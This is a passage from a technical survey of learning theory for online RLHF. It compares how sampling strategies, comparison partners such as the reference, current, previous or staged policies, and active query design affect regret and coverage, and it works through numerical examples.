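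X ≤ a · ε · √X + b · ε²,

where a and b are constants. This is possible only if X is at most a constant times ε².

The argument works for any strongly convex penalty. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* by Lee, Hong and colleagues, therefore concludes that fast rates are not specific to the KL divergence. The bound also averages the error under the greedy policy itself, so the proof avoids the replacement that gives Wu and colleagues an exponential factor.

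However, the estimate has to be accurate against every possible opponent, and the data contain only the opponents that the learner used. Lee and colleagues therefore assume feature diversity, which means that some available policy varies its features in every direction by at least C_min. In each round of their algorithm, the greedy policy supplies the first response and this exploration policy supplies the second. As in Wu and colleagues' work, the second response adds no regret.

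The exploration policy ignores what the learner is uncertain about, so this isn't deliberate exploration in the usual sense. But the theorem does assume a source of varied responses, and it doesn't show that greedy sampling would produce them on its own.

With β and C_min included, the two regret bounds mentioned earlier are, ignoring constants,

d⁴ · (log T)² / (β · C_min) and d² · √T · log T / √C_min.

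The second bound doesn't depend on β, so it still applies when the penalty vanishes. The bound of Wu and colleagues is much less useful in that case, because optimizing unpenalized performance requires a small β, which makes exp(1/β) very large. Setting β = 2/log T keeps this factor at √T, but the bound on average loss per round then falls only as 1/log T. Lee and colleagues prove that no choice of β makes the resulting bound on total regret grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1.

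Bounds that depend on 1/C_min can still grow exponentially in 1/β, even without an explicit exponential factor. In the example of Xie and colleagues, if the two responses have features (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the reference policy is used for exploration, C_min is the probability that the reference policy produces A, which is exp(−1/(8β)). With β = 0.02, 1/C_min is 518. An exploration policy that chooses A and B equally often would reduce 1/C_min to 2, but a developer who has such a policy has already solved the exploration problem.

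Lee and colleagues also state that, without the diversity assumption, exp(1/β) replaces 1/C_min under a KL penalty. Under a chi-squared penalty, the replacement is only 1/β, because no optimal policy can then make a response more than 1/β times as likely as the reference policy does. For β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 10. They also cite a 2025 method by Nayak and colleagues that uses optimism and has the same dependence on d and T, with neither an exponential factor nor a diversity assumption, although its analysis covers only a single prompt.

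### Explore-then-commit

The simplest way to use a good exploration policy is to separate exploring from exploiting. Lee and colleagues' explore-then-commit algorithm uses the exploration policy for both responses in the first T₀ rounds. It then estimates Θ once, computes the equilibrium policy, and uses that policy for both responses in all remaining rounds.

Explore-then-commit has lower regret than usual here because the loss bound is quadratic in the estimation error. After T₀ comparisons, the squared error is of order r/T₀, where 2r is the largest rank that Θ can have and is small if a few patterns explain most preferences. The regret is then about T₀ from the exploration rounds plus Tr/(βT₀) from the remaining rounds. This sum is smallest when T₀ is about √(rT/β), so the regret grows as √T. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the best T₀ would give the usual T^(2/3) rate.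 With r = 1, β = 1 and a million rounds, the regret is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

Lee and colleagues emphasize that the bound has no explicit power of d, unlike the bound for greedy sampling, which has d⁴. But it includes a factor of 1/C_min², which is at least d² because C_min is at most 1/d. For ten features, this factor is at least 100. The theorem also requires T to be at least of order dr/C_min⁴, which for ten features is at least 100,000 rounds even with r = 1.

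### Greedy learning when contexts vary

The diversity assumption comes from an older literature on contextual bandits, in which a learner sees some information about each case before choosing an option. Lee and colleagues list papers, from Goldenshluger and Zeevi in 2013 to Kim and Oh in 2024, in which greedy algorithms have regret that grows only as a power of log T when the contexts vary enough.

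A clinic that chooses between two drugs for patients of different ages and weights may underrate one drug overall, but its estimate may still favor that drug for some patients, and their results help correct the estimate. If the patients were all identical, the clinic could get stuck, like the learner in the two-option example. Lee and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition, such as the one Kim and Oh propose, would be enough for learning from comparisons.

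Prompts for a language model also vary a great deal, but this helps less when the learner has only comparisons, because the variety has to appear between two responses to the same prompt. Requests for birthday poems lead to verse, and requests to explain the tides usually lead to prose. If both responses to each prompt take the usual form for that prompt, annotators never compare verse with prose, however many prompts they see.

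## The case that on-policy data improve their own coverage

Wu and colleagues draw one response in each pair from the reference policy, which never improves. Kim and colleagues draw both responses from the current policy and study how coverage changes as that policy improves.

Their learner runs DPO in rounds. In each round it samples n pairs from the current policy, an annotator picks the winner of each, and the learner fits a new policy to that batch alone. The DPO loss always uses the original reference policy, so the target is still the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective J. The learner adds no bonus for uncertainty. Because the learner discards earlier batches, the proof doesn't require the argument about mixtures of past policies.

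### How one batch improves the next

Suppose the reference policy answers the tides prompt in verse 1% of the time, and annotators like verse, which now adds 1.15 to the true reward. With β = 0.25, the target policy uses verse half the time.

Of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, only about 20 contrast verse with prose. That gives a standard error of about 0.53 for the estimated value of verse. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the new policy uses verse 11% of the time, and if it is too high, 89%. Both policies are far from the target, but about 194 of their next 1,000 pairs contrast verse with prose. Continuing with errors of one standard error gives:

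| Round | Verse in the sampling policy | Mixed pairs per 1,000 | Standard error | Verse in the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20 | 0.53 | 11% or 89% |
| 2 | 11% or 89% | 194 | 0.17 | 34% or 66% |
| 3 | 34% or 66% | 448 | 0.11 | 39% or 61% |

A learner that drew all its pairs from the reference policy would need about 22,600 comparisons in total, instead of 3,000, to match the precision of round 3.

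Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. If the batch is large enough, each update moves the policy into a region around the target where every policy covers the target better than before. The next batch is then more informative, and the region shrinks again.

### The local coverage coefficient

The theorem covers linear softmax policies, which are the Gibbs policies for linear rewards. In their closed form, r(response)/β becomes θ · φ(response), where θ is the vector of reward weights divided by β and the feature vectors φ have length at most 1. The distance between two policies is the length of the difference between their θ vectors. (The paper also allows other norms.)

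The local coverage coefficient C(r) is the coverage measure from the offline lower bound: the largest feature-covariance factor among all sampling policies within distance r of the target. (Song and colleagues' local coverage instead concerns policies near the reference policy.)

At distance 0, the coefficient is 1. At distance r, it is at most exp(2r), because moving θ by r changes both exp(θ · φ) and Z by at most a factor of exp(r).

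### The shrinking region

Suppose the current policy is within distance r of the target. As in the earlier bounds, a good fit to the batch makes the estimate of θ accurate in the directions in which the current policy's features vary. Replacing the current policy's covariance with the target's costs a factor of at most C(r). If the target's features vary by at least λ in every direction, the new policy is within a distance r_next of the target, where

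r_next² = ξ · C(r).

The number ξ is proportional to 1/n, apart from a logarithm, and also depends on β, λ and the number of features.

To see how this works, take a starting distance of 4, β = 0.25, the worst-case coverage exp(2r), and batches large enough that ξ = 0.001:

| Round | Distance before, at most | Coverage factor, at most | Distance after, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.73 |
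| 2 | 1.73 | 31.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 1.08 | 0.033 |

The shortfall on J is at most β times the squared distance. This bound is 0.75 after the first round, when rewards can differ by at most 2, so the first policy may still be poor. The bound falls to 0.008 after the second round and 0.0003 after the fourth. Guaranteeing the same final distance with pairs from the reference policy would take about 2,770 batches by the same formula, instead of four.

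Rounds after that hardly help, because the distance can't fall much below √ξ, or 0.032. Halving this limit requires batches four times as large.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't be used to decide how many comparisons to collect. With the theorem's constants, ten features and a 99% chance of success, ξ = 0.001 requires about 150 billion comparisons per round, even if the target's features vary as much as possible in every direction.

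### The convergence theorem

Let R be the limit on the distance between the reference policy and the target. Kim and colleagues prove that once each batch exceeds a threshold of order C(R), the error falls exponentially in the number of rounds until it reaches the floor set by the batch size. Getting within distance ε of the target takes about log(R/ε) rounds. Ignoring constants and further logarithms, the total number of comparisons is

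log(R/ε) · max(C(R), R²/ε²).

If the threshold is the larger of the two terms, the total is about log(1/ε) times the threshold. A learner that only uses pairs from the reference policy needs about C(R)/ε² in the worst case, by the lower bound described earlier. For ε = 0.01 and worst-case coverage, the totals compare as follows:

| R | Threshold | Reference policy only | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
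| 4 | 3,000 | 30 million | 1 million |
| 8 | 8.9 million | 89 billion | 59 million |

Kim and colleagues call the gap exponential because log(1/ε) replaces 1/ε² as the factor multiplying coverage. High precision still requires a lot of data. In the first row, R²/ε² is 160,000, far above the threshold, and accounts for nearly all of the on-policy total. On-policy sampling helps because coverage no longer multiplies that term.

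Batches can vary in size. The number of comparisons needed to halve the distance r is proportional to C(r)/r². With worst-case coverage, this number is 25 times as large at a distance of 4 as at 1, and 17 times as large at 0.1 as at 1. A learner can therefore start with a large batch, use smaller ones as coverage improves, and finish with a large batch for precision. If C(r) grows fast enough with distance, the total number of comparisons is roughly that of the first and last batches combined.

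*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, 2026) also divides preference training into two stages, the first of which benefits from diverse data and the second from high-quality data. This is consistent with the account above, in which on-policy pairs are least informative at the start.

### When the first batch is too small

If the batches in the four-round example were a tenth as large, ξ would be 0.01, and the bound on the distance after round 1 would be 5.5, which is worse than the starting distance of 4. The theorem requires the first update to bring the learner within 1/(2β) of the target, which is 2 here, so it would stop applying once the batches were more than about 25% smaller.

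Coverage can also get worse. In the verse example, a batch of 50 pairs from the reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no mixed pair, in which case the learner finds out nothing about verse. If the batch contains one mixed pair, prose wins it 24% of the time, and the learner then gives verse the lowest reward allowed. With a limit of 2 on reward differences, the new policy uses verse about once in 295,000 responses, so later on-policy batches are very unlikely to reveal the mistake.

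The threshold can grow exponentially with the distance between the reference policy and the target. In the construction behind the offline lower bound, it is about exp(R). Kim and colleagues assume that βR is about 1, meaning that true rewards stay bounded, and note that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. R is then between 10 and 100, so the threshold in that construction is between about 22,000 and 10⁴³. Coverage may grow much more slowly in practice, perhaps only as a power of R, but nobody has measured it in this form for a language model. If rewards aren't bounded, the required batch also grows as exp(2R_max), where R_max is the reward range.

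The theorem is consistent with Xie and colleagues' example, in which online DPO stays stuck because it never samples the better response. Kim and colleagues accept that any learner starting from the reference policy must first draw enough samples to find better responses. Their learner does this in the first batch, and the gain comes afterward.

### What the assumptions do

With linear softmax policies, a policy close to the target is guaranteed to cover it well. A more flexible policy can be close to the target on average and still almost never produce some response that the target favors. For general function classes, Kim and colleagues therefore have to assume that coverage improves near the target. Whether this holds for a neural network is the main thing a developer would want to know.

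**Realizability** requires that the learner can represent the target policy. Without it, the bound gains an error term that more data can't remove.

**The target must vary in every direction.** The required batch is proportional to 1/λ, and λ is tiny when the target is nearly deterministic. In Xie and colleagues' example with β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives the worse response about once in 139 million samples. If a single feature distinguishes the two responses, 1/λ is also about 139 million. Kim and colleagues avoid the dependence on both λ and coverage with a sampler based on optimal experimental design.

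**Exact Bradley-Terry labels.** If the annotator is an AI system with systematic biases, the policy converges to that system's preferences. If the preferences don't fit any reward function, the policy may not converge at all. When labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy that best fits unlimited comparisons doesn't depend on which policy supplied the pairs, but otherwise it can.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume a reward function. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, the reference policy is uniform, and all pairs are on-policy. The paper's conditions imply that the policy keeps oscillating if β is below about 0.115 and settles if β is above about 0.173. The paper reports similar behavior for DPO.

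It is less clear how often such cycles arise. The same paper constructs win probabilities from human ratings of four responses per prompt and finds 118 cases with cycles and 4,924 with a strongly consistent order. The 118 may be an overcount, because each pair was scored on a randomly chosen quality, which can itself create cycles.

**Exact optimization.** Each round must find the minimum of the DPO loss, which is realistic for linear softmax policies because the loss is convex. Training by small policy-gradient steps can behave very differently. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for REINFORCE, a basic method that learns from observed rewards instead of comparisons. In the paper's example, the starting policy gives an optimal response at least one time in six, so 30 samples would almost certainly include one. During training,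 the average reward rises steadily while the probability of an optimal response first falls to nearly zero. Learning then almost stops because the gradient that would raise this probability shrinks with it.

This "coverage collapse" happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty toward the starting policy. It shows that on-policy training can raise the average reward while coverage of the best responses gets worse. It isn't a counterexample to the theorem about DPO, because both the update and the goal are different.

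### Reward distillation

A developer who already has a reward model can use it instead of an annotator. In reward distillation, the learner samples two responses from its current policy and uses the reward model to compute the difference in their rewards. It then adjusts the policy so that the difference in its implied rewards, β · log(π(response) / π_ref(response)), matches the reward model's difference. Unlike a human comparison, the reward model gives the size of the difference without noise. Kim and colleagues prove that the error therefore shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, until it reaches the reward model's own error. The proof again requires coverage to improve near the target, but with coverage measured by average absolute deviations instead of variances.

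REBEL, an earlier distillation method, replaces π_ref in this formula with the previous round's policy. Kim and colleagues object that each round then applies the full reward again, so after K rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(K · r/β). Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. The better response should get 73% of their combined probability, but after five rounds it gets 99.3%. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues either keep the original reference policy or subtract the reward that earlier rounds have already applied.

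Huang and colleagues recommend resetting the reference policy, which Kim and colleagues reject. Resets allow a strong KL penalty in each round, which prevents coverage collapse, while the policy can still change a lot over many small steps. Huang and colleagues prove that an on-policy version of REBEL reaches nearly the highest possible reward, and that the resources it needs depend on how often the starting policy gives optimal responses. The recommendations differ because Huang and colleagues want the highest reward, while Kim and colleagues want the policy that balances reward against the KL penalty.

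Distillation improves coverage only for fitting the policy to the reward model. It can't correct the reward model's error, which still depends on the pairs that people compared earlier.

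## The case that the comparison partner matters most

An optimistic learner tries a response because it might be better than some alternative. It finds out only if annotators compare the response with that alternative or with something of similar quality. Li and Yan argue that existing optimistic methods neglect the choice of comparison partner. These methods try uncertain responses, but the comparisons they make don't resolve the important uncertainty.

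### Two poor responses compared with each other

In the first example, the reference policy has no coverage problem because it produces each of the three possible responses to a single prompt a third of the time. Response A has reward 1, and B and C have reward 0. The learner uses VPO, the optimistic method that draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy and measures achievable reward relative to a fixed calibration policy. Here, the calibration policy produces A more than half the time.

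The learner starts from a uniform policy, so there is a 4/9 chance that the first pair doesn't include A. In that case, the data provide no information about A's reward. The bonus is largest if some response beats A, the calibration policy's usual response, by as much as possible, so the learner assumes that A has reward 0 and that B or C has the highest reward it considers possible, R_max. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, its next policy produces A at most once in 22,000 samples. The next pair will almost certainly leave A out again, so the learner will make the same assumption about A.

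Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 4/(9e) (about 16%), the learner's shortfall stays at or above 1/2 from the second round until round exp(R_max/β)/2. The result holds for any bonus strength if R_max is at least 3β. With the values above, that period lasts about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.05, it lasts about 243 million.

In the earlier example of Xie and colleagues, greedy sampling fails because the reference policy almost never produces the good response. Here the reference policy often produces the good response, but the optimism bonus makes it rare. The learner correctly treats B as possibly better than A, but it keeps comparing B with C instead of A.

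### Easy wins over a weak partner

One fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, since the bonus is relative to that policy. Li and Yan note that XPO and SELM can be seen as doing this with the reference policy as the calibration policy. Their second example shows how this can fail when the reference policy is weak.

Suppose A has reward 10, B has reward 8 and C has reward 0. The reference policy produces A and B with probability 1 in 10,000 each, and otherwise produces C. The optimistic learner soon favors A and B, but the comparison partner is nearly always C. A beats C 99.995% of the time and B beats C 99.97% of the time, so both win almost every comparison. The learner therefore gives A and B the same maximum reward and picks each about half the time. With β = 0.1, this puts it about 0.93 below the optimum on the objective J.

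If annotators compared A with B directly, A would win 88% of the time, and about 10 comparisons would estimate the difference in reward with a standard error of 1. The same precision would take about 50,000 comparisons with C. Even a small rate of careless mistakes by annotators would hide the difference between A's and B's win rates against C, which is only 0.03 percentage points.

In general, let the reference policy produce A and B with probability 1/κ each, let the top reward be R_max, and let B's reward be 2 lower. Li and Yan prove that, for β up to 1 and κ up to exp(R_max/β), the shortfall has at least a 1 in 64 chance of staying above 0.01 from the second round until round κ or exp(R_max)/2, whichever is smaller. In the example, that limit is 10,000 rounds. The bound of 0.01 is loose, given the loss of 0.93.

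This failure requires both a weak reference policy and a wide reward range. If κ is small, the reference policy soon supplies A or B as the partner. If R_max is 5, the bound covers only 74 rounds, however large κ is.

### Pairing successive policies

Li and Yan change both the partner and the benchmark for the bonus. In each round, their learner draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. After the annotator's choice, it picks the reward function that maximizes

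log-likelihood + α · (best achievable score relative to the current policy),

and adopts the optimal policy for that reward function. This new policy favors responses that might beat the current one. The next round then compares responses from these two policies, so the annotator's choice bears directly on the question that led the learner to change its policy.

This addresses both examples. In the first, if the current policy favors B and C, the bonus is now largest for a reward function under which A beats both. The next policy then tries A, which is compared with B or C. In the second, once two successive policies split their choices between A and B, half of all pairs compare A with B.

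The regret bound depends on how far the reference policy departs from human preferences. Suppose that whenever annotators prefer one response to another by odds of at least τ, the reference policy produces the preferred one at least 1/κ times as often as the other. Then, with high probability, the regret is at most of order

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · (a polynomial in R_max, log T and the number of responses).

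The exponent of T is 0.5 for β = 0, 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1. No factor is exponential in R_max or 1/β. A poor reference policy also matters little when β is small. With κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1, for example, κ^β is 2.5. By contrast, the second example suggests that regret with a reference partner can grow at least in proportion to κ.

Li and Yan prove this only for a bandit without prompts, in which the learner estimates a separate reward for every response. The polynomial includes the cube of the number of responses, so the bound is useless for a language model. Even with ten responses, R_max = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the polynomial is about 2 million before constants, while a learner that picked the worst response every time would lose only 50,000 in reward. The result therefore describes how regret scales, and a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect.

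Earlier optimistic methods have regret that grows more slowly with T, at a rate of √T, but with exponential factors. Li and Yan conjecture that removing those factors always requires a slower rate that depends on β. They reason that a stronger KL penalty slows learning by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy. But the guarantees for greedy sampling improve as the penalty gets stronger. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, greedy sampling with a reference partner has regret of order log T, so T^0.67 is not the best possible rate in this setting.

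Using the previous policy as the partner doesn't by itself remove the exponential factor. Feng and Fu's Thompson sampling method uses the same partner, and its regret bound still grows exponentially with the largest reward gap. Li and Yan also change the bonus, and their proof uses both changes.

### Where exp(R_max) comes from

The second example also helps explain why the earlier guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range. Chen and colleagues trace the exponential factor to the conversion of win-probability errors into reward errors, which depends on the partner:

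reward error ≈ (win-probability error) / (slope of the logistic function at the gap between the response and its partner).

At a reward gap of 10, the slope of the win probability is about 1/22,000, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in that probability can correspond to an error of about 2 in the reward. A proof that allows for the largest possible gap has to include a factor of about exp(R_max), but a better-matched comparison partner makes the gap smaller.

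Chen and colleagues make this precise with a lemma. Suppose a response's reward is at most 1 higher than its partner's. The response's shortfall in reward from the best response is then at most

20 · R_max · (shortfall in win probability against that partner).

The proof has two cases, depending on whether the best response wins at least 80% of the time. A response at most 1 unit above its partner wins at most 73% of the time. If the best response wins at least 80%, the two win rates therefore differ by more than 5 percentage points, and 20 · R_max · 0.05 already equals R_max, the largest possible shortfall. If the best response wins less than 80%, the other response may win less than 45%, which again leaves a difference of at least 5 points. Otherwise, all the gaps are small and the logistic curve is steep over that range.

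The condition is one-sided, so the partner can be much better than the response. A strong partner beats two bad responses almost every time, so these comparisons don't show which of the two is better, but the learner doesn't need to know. The best response would win at least half its comparisons with the same partner, so both bad responses are easy to rule out.

### A bonus on win probability

Chen and colleagues build their algorithm, SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), on this lemma. It runs in stages, with a fixed partner policy in each. Within a stage, the learner draws the first response from its current policy and the second from the partner. It then picks the reward function r that maximizes

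log-likelihood + α · (probability, under r, that r's optimal policy beats the partner).

VPO and XPO instead base their bonus on achievable reward. Suppose the partner's reward is 0, and two reward functions that fit the data equally well give an untried response rewards of 5 and 10. Ignoring the KL penalty, a bonus on reward is about twice as large for the second function. A bonus on win probability is nearly the same for both, because that probability rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%. It still gives the learner a reason to try the response, but hardly any reason to prefer the higher estimate, which comparisons with this partner could not test.

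As with DPO, the learner can fit the policy directly. The practical version adds this bonus to the DPO objective for each past partner response:

α · σ(−β · log(π(partner) / π_ref(partner))).

Like XPO's bonus, SE-POPO's bonus favors policies that give the partner's responses low probability. Each further tenfold cut in that probability increases XPO's bonus by the same amount, but it increases SE-POPO's by less and less as the logistic function approaches 1. Dropping the part of the bonus that would require fresh samples from the policy changes its value by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the change is small when β is small.

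### Replacing the partner in stages

A better bonus doesn't help if the partner remains weak. SE-POPO starts with the reference policy as the partner. After each stage, the uniform mixture of that stage's policies becomes the next partner, and the learner starts again from the reference policy. The number of stages is R_max, rounded up.

To see why this works, suppose for simplicity that each policy always gives a single response, and that the reference policy's response falls 5 units short of the best one. Suppose also that each stage is long enough to bring the learner's win rate within 5 percentage points of the best response's.

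| Stage | Partner's shortfall | Best response's win rate | New policy's win rate | New policy's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 89.9% | 84.9% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 61.3% | 56.3% | 0.21 |

The new policy wins 94.3% of the time, so it must be 2.8 units better than its original partner. The first stage can't show whether it is the best possible policy, but it is a much more informative partner for the second stage. If the learner kept the original partner, limiting the shortfall to 0.21 would require a win rate within 0.15 percentage points of the best response's. Because the error shrinks as 1/√T, reaching that precision would take about 1,100 times as many comparisons as a single stage.

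Real policies give several responses, so the proof is more complicated. A policy could win nearly every comparison and still give a terrible response now and then. The proof therefore tracks how often the partner is more than 1 unit worse than the best response. After all the stages, this happens in at most about R_max² · √(d/T) of cases, where T is the number of rounds per stage and d is the number of features. Each case can cost up to R_max, so the final shortfall is about R_max³ · √(d/T). Bringing this down to ε takes about d · R_max⁶/ε² comparisons per stage. With R_max stages, the total is

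d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²,

ignoring constants and further logarithms, where N is the number of candidate reward functions.

SE-POPO's bound shows that, under its assumptions, a learner can avoid the exponential growth that Xie and colleagues considered intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. For R_max = 5, SE-POPO's factor of R_max⁷ is about 78,000, while XPO's factor is about 485 million. However, both are upper bounds, and the lower bound for a reference partner grows only as exp(R_max), which is smaller than R_max⁷ when R_max is any whole number from 2 to 21. For moderate reward ranges, SE-POPO therefore has a better guarantee than XPO, but the theory doesn't prove that it needs fewer comparisons.

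Li and Yan present their algorithm, published later in 2025, as the first for online RLHF with regret polynomial in all model parameters. SE-POPO's guarantee instead bounds the number of comparisons needed to find a good final policy. Its regret can be high in the early stages because the learner's responses may still be several units of reward below the best response.

### What SE-POPO assumes

The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This differs from the usual assumption that rewards are linear, because the logistic function of a linear reward is not linear in the same features. If every pair of responses had its own feature, any set of win probabilities would be linear, but d would then be the number of pairs. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other classes by replacing d with a version of the eluder dimension,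 which can also be very large.

The assumption may account for much of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also measure regret in win probabilities, but they assume linear rewards, and their bound for DEPO again has a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights. The factor may be avoidable with linear rewards, since it could come from DEPO's bonus or from a loose proof. But measuring regret in win probabilities is not enough on its own to remove the factor from a proof.

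SE-POPO's guarantee is for reward without the KL penalty. It requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and assumes the best policy has a moderate KL divergence from the reference policy. This assumption easily holds even when the best response is rare, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the response's rarity. The difficulty of finding that response enters the guarantee through d instead. In their language-model experiments, Chen and colleagues draw both responses from the current policy, so those experiments don't test the staged schedule.

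### Four partners compared

| Partner | What a comparison reveals | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (XPO) | Whether a response beats a typical response from before training | The learner's responses all win easily, so it can't rank them |
| Current policy (online DPO, VPO) | Which of two currently favored responses is better | The policy has dropped a good response, or gives the same response twice |
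| Previous policy (Li and Yan) | Whether the latest change to the policy is an improvement | Successive policies are nearly identical, or both omit a good response and no bonus brings it back |
| Periodically updated policy (SE-POPO) | Whether a response beats the result of the previous stage | A stage is too short to improve the policy, so the next partner is no better |

DEPO's practical version also updates its partner periodically, replacing it with a copy of the current policy after a set number of rounds. Frequent updates keep the partner close in quality to the current policy, but they make the two policies more alike. Zhang and colleagues say they keep the partner fixed between updates to stabilize sampling.

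### The case for keeping the reference policy

A reference partner also keeps responses in the data after the learner has stopped favoring them. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Li and Yan's first example is such a case. If the partner in that example were drawn from the uniform reference policy, A would have less than a 2% chance of being absent from ten rounds in a row.

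As in the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues, this protection works even if the learner has badly underrated a response. An updated partner doesn't provide it, because once two successive policies have both stopped producing a response, only a bonus or chance will bring it back. Li and Yan combine their updated partner with an optimism bonus, as do Chen and colleagues, so their results don't show that a greedy learner could safely do without the reference partner.

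The two sides also assume different reward ranges. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so no response beats another more than 73% of the time. For the same feature difference, even the most lopsided pair then provides 79% as much information as an evenly matched one. With a reward gap of 5, a pair provides less than 3% as much.

Chen and colleagues motivate their work with questions that have a unique correct answer, for which preferences are heavily skewed. But if every answer is either right or wrong, a wrong answer works well as the comparison partner, because a right answer beats it almost every time and another wrong answer beats it about half the time. Drawing the partner from the reference policy becomes a problem when several responses are all far better than that policy's responses but still differ in quality, which is more likely late in training.

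A developer can also choose a comparison partner other than the original reference policy or a recent one. XPO's guarantee holds for any fixed partner, so a developer with access to a stronger model could use that. Another option is a uniform mixture over past policies, in which the reference policy's share falls to 1/t by round t. Kim and colleagues show that, for linear softmax policies, one sampling policy computed before training can guarantee near-optimal coverage in every later round. The developer chooses this policy for the feature directions it covers, so it doesn't need updating.

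## The case for choosing queries by design

Most of the methods so far take each prompt as it comes and choose only the responses. But a developer usually has the whole list of prompts in advance and can decide which ones to send to annotators. Advocates of query design argue that the learner should choose both the prompt and the pair of responses based on how informative the comparison would be, even if the current policy would never produce either response.

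### One prompt in a hundred thousand

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct an example in which choosing prompts at random fails. Each of N prompts has two responses, and the learner can make only T comparisons, where T is much smaller than N. For every prompt but one, the feature difference between the better response and the worse one is (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α · (1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is higher by α/2 on every prompt.

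The learner draws prompts uniformly at random and fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, using a weight vector of length at most α. Suppose it never draws the rare prompt, and the better response wins every comparison. The best fit then puts all the weight on the first feature. With this fit, the learner chooses correctly on the other N − 1 prompts, but on the rare prompt it scores the better response α/2 below the worse one and so chooses wrongly.

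Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), which gives the worse response a 1/N chance of winning any comparison. Each round also has a 1/N chance of drawing the rare prompt. The probability that neither event occurs in T rounds is therefore (1 − 1/N)^(2T), which is at least 1 − 2T/N. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 comparisons, the learner fails at least 98% of the time and loses log(99,999), or about 11.5 units of reward, on the rare prompt.

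This loss looks large because Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt. The loss is about 0.0001 when averaged over all prompts. A developer might accept that average loss if the rare prompt is a request for an unusual poem, but not if it is a question about a drug overdose.

### Active preference optimization

Their algorithm, active preference optimization (APO), repeats three steps:

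1. Fit the reward weights to all comparisons so far.
2. For every prompt and every pair of available responses, compute the uncertainty √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where z is the feature difference and H is the information matrix plus a small multiple of the identity.
3. Send the annotator the prompt and pair with the largest uncertainty.

After T rounds, APO averages the estimated weights from all rounds and gives each prompt the response with the highest reward under that average.

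In the example, all feature differences have the same length, so the first choice is a tie. If APO picks a common prompt, its uncertainty about the first feature shrinks, and the rare prompt has the largest uncertainty in round two. The better response wins both comparisons with probability 99.998%, and the maximum-likelihood fit to those two comparisons is exactly the true weights.

In general, Das and colleagues prove that APO's shortfall on the worst prompt is, with high probability, at most of order

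d · √(κ/T),

ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. As in Feng and Fu's bound, κ is the inverse of the smallest logistic slope. The number of comparisons needed for a given shortfall therefore grows in proportion to κ, whereas in an earlier bound by Mehta and colleagues it grows as κ². Das and colleagues believe that the remaining dependence is unavoidable when the shortfall is measured in reward.

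The theorem gives no useful guarantee in the paper's own example, where κ is about N², or 10 billion. APO succeeds there because each comparison is almost certain to favor the better option, which the worst-case bound doesn't take into account.

Annotators also work in batches. The practical version of APO sends out the most uncertain pairs together and updates its uncertainty only afterward, so a batch can fill up with near-copies of one pair. To plan a whole batch, a developer has to decide how to divide the comparisons among the available pairs.

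### G-optimal design

A design gives each available feature difference z a share w_z of the comparisons. The shares determine the matrix

M = sum over available pairs of w_z · z zᵀ.

If all pairs are about equally well matched, the variance of the estimated reward difference for a pair is proportional to zᵀ M⁻¹ z divided by the number of comparisons. A G-optimal design is the set of shares that minimizes the largest of these variances. The calculation uses no labels, so a developer can do it before hiring annotators.

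In the tides example, suppose that one kind of pair differs only in whether the reply gives a concrete example, another only in whether it is in verse, and a third in both, with a verse reply that gives an example against a prose reply that doesn't. The values of zᵀ M⁻¹ z under three designs are:

| Shares (example, verse, both) | Example | Verse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1%, 0% | 1 | 101 | 102 |
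| 50%, 50%, 0% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row has the same proportions as the lopsided dataset described earlier. The last row is the G-optimal design. With 1,010 comparisons between evenly matched replies, it reduces the largest standard error from 0.64 to 0.09.

No design can bring the largest value below d, which is 2 here, because the average of the values, weighted by the design's own shares, is always d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some design brings the largest value down to exactly d, provided the available pairs cover every direction. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often the reference policy produces the responses. A G-optimal design can therefore supply the good exploration policy that explore-then-commit assumes.

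The same shares also maximize the determinant of M, a criterion called D-optimality. In a two-dimensional illustration, *Reviving The Classics* found that D-optimal selection often compares many responses with a single anchor response.

### Convergence in two rounds

Kim and colleagues adapt G-optimal design to preference learning, where annotators can compare responses only within a prompt. Their preferential design has three parts:

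1. For each prompt, find the G-optimal distribution over responses, measuring each response's features from their average under that distribution.
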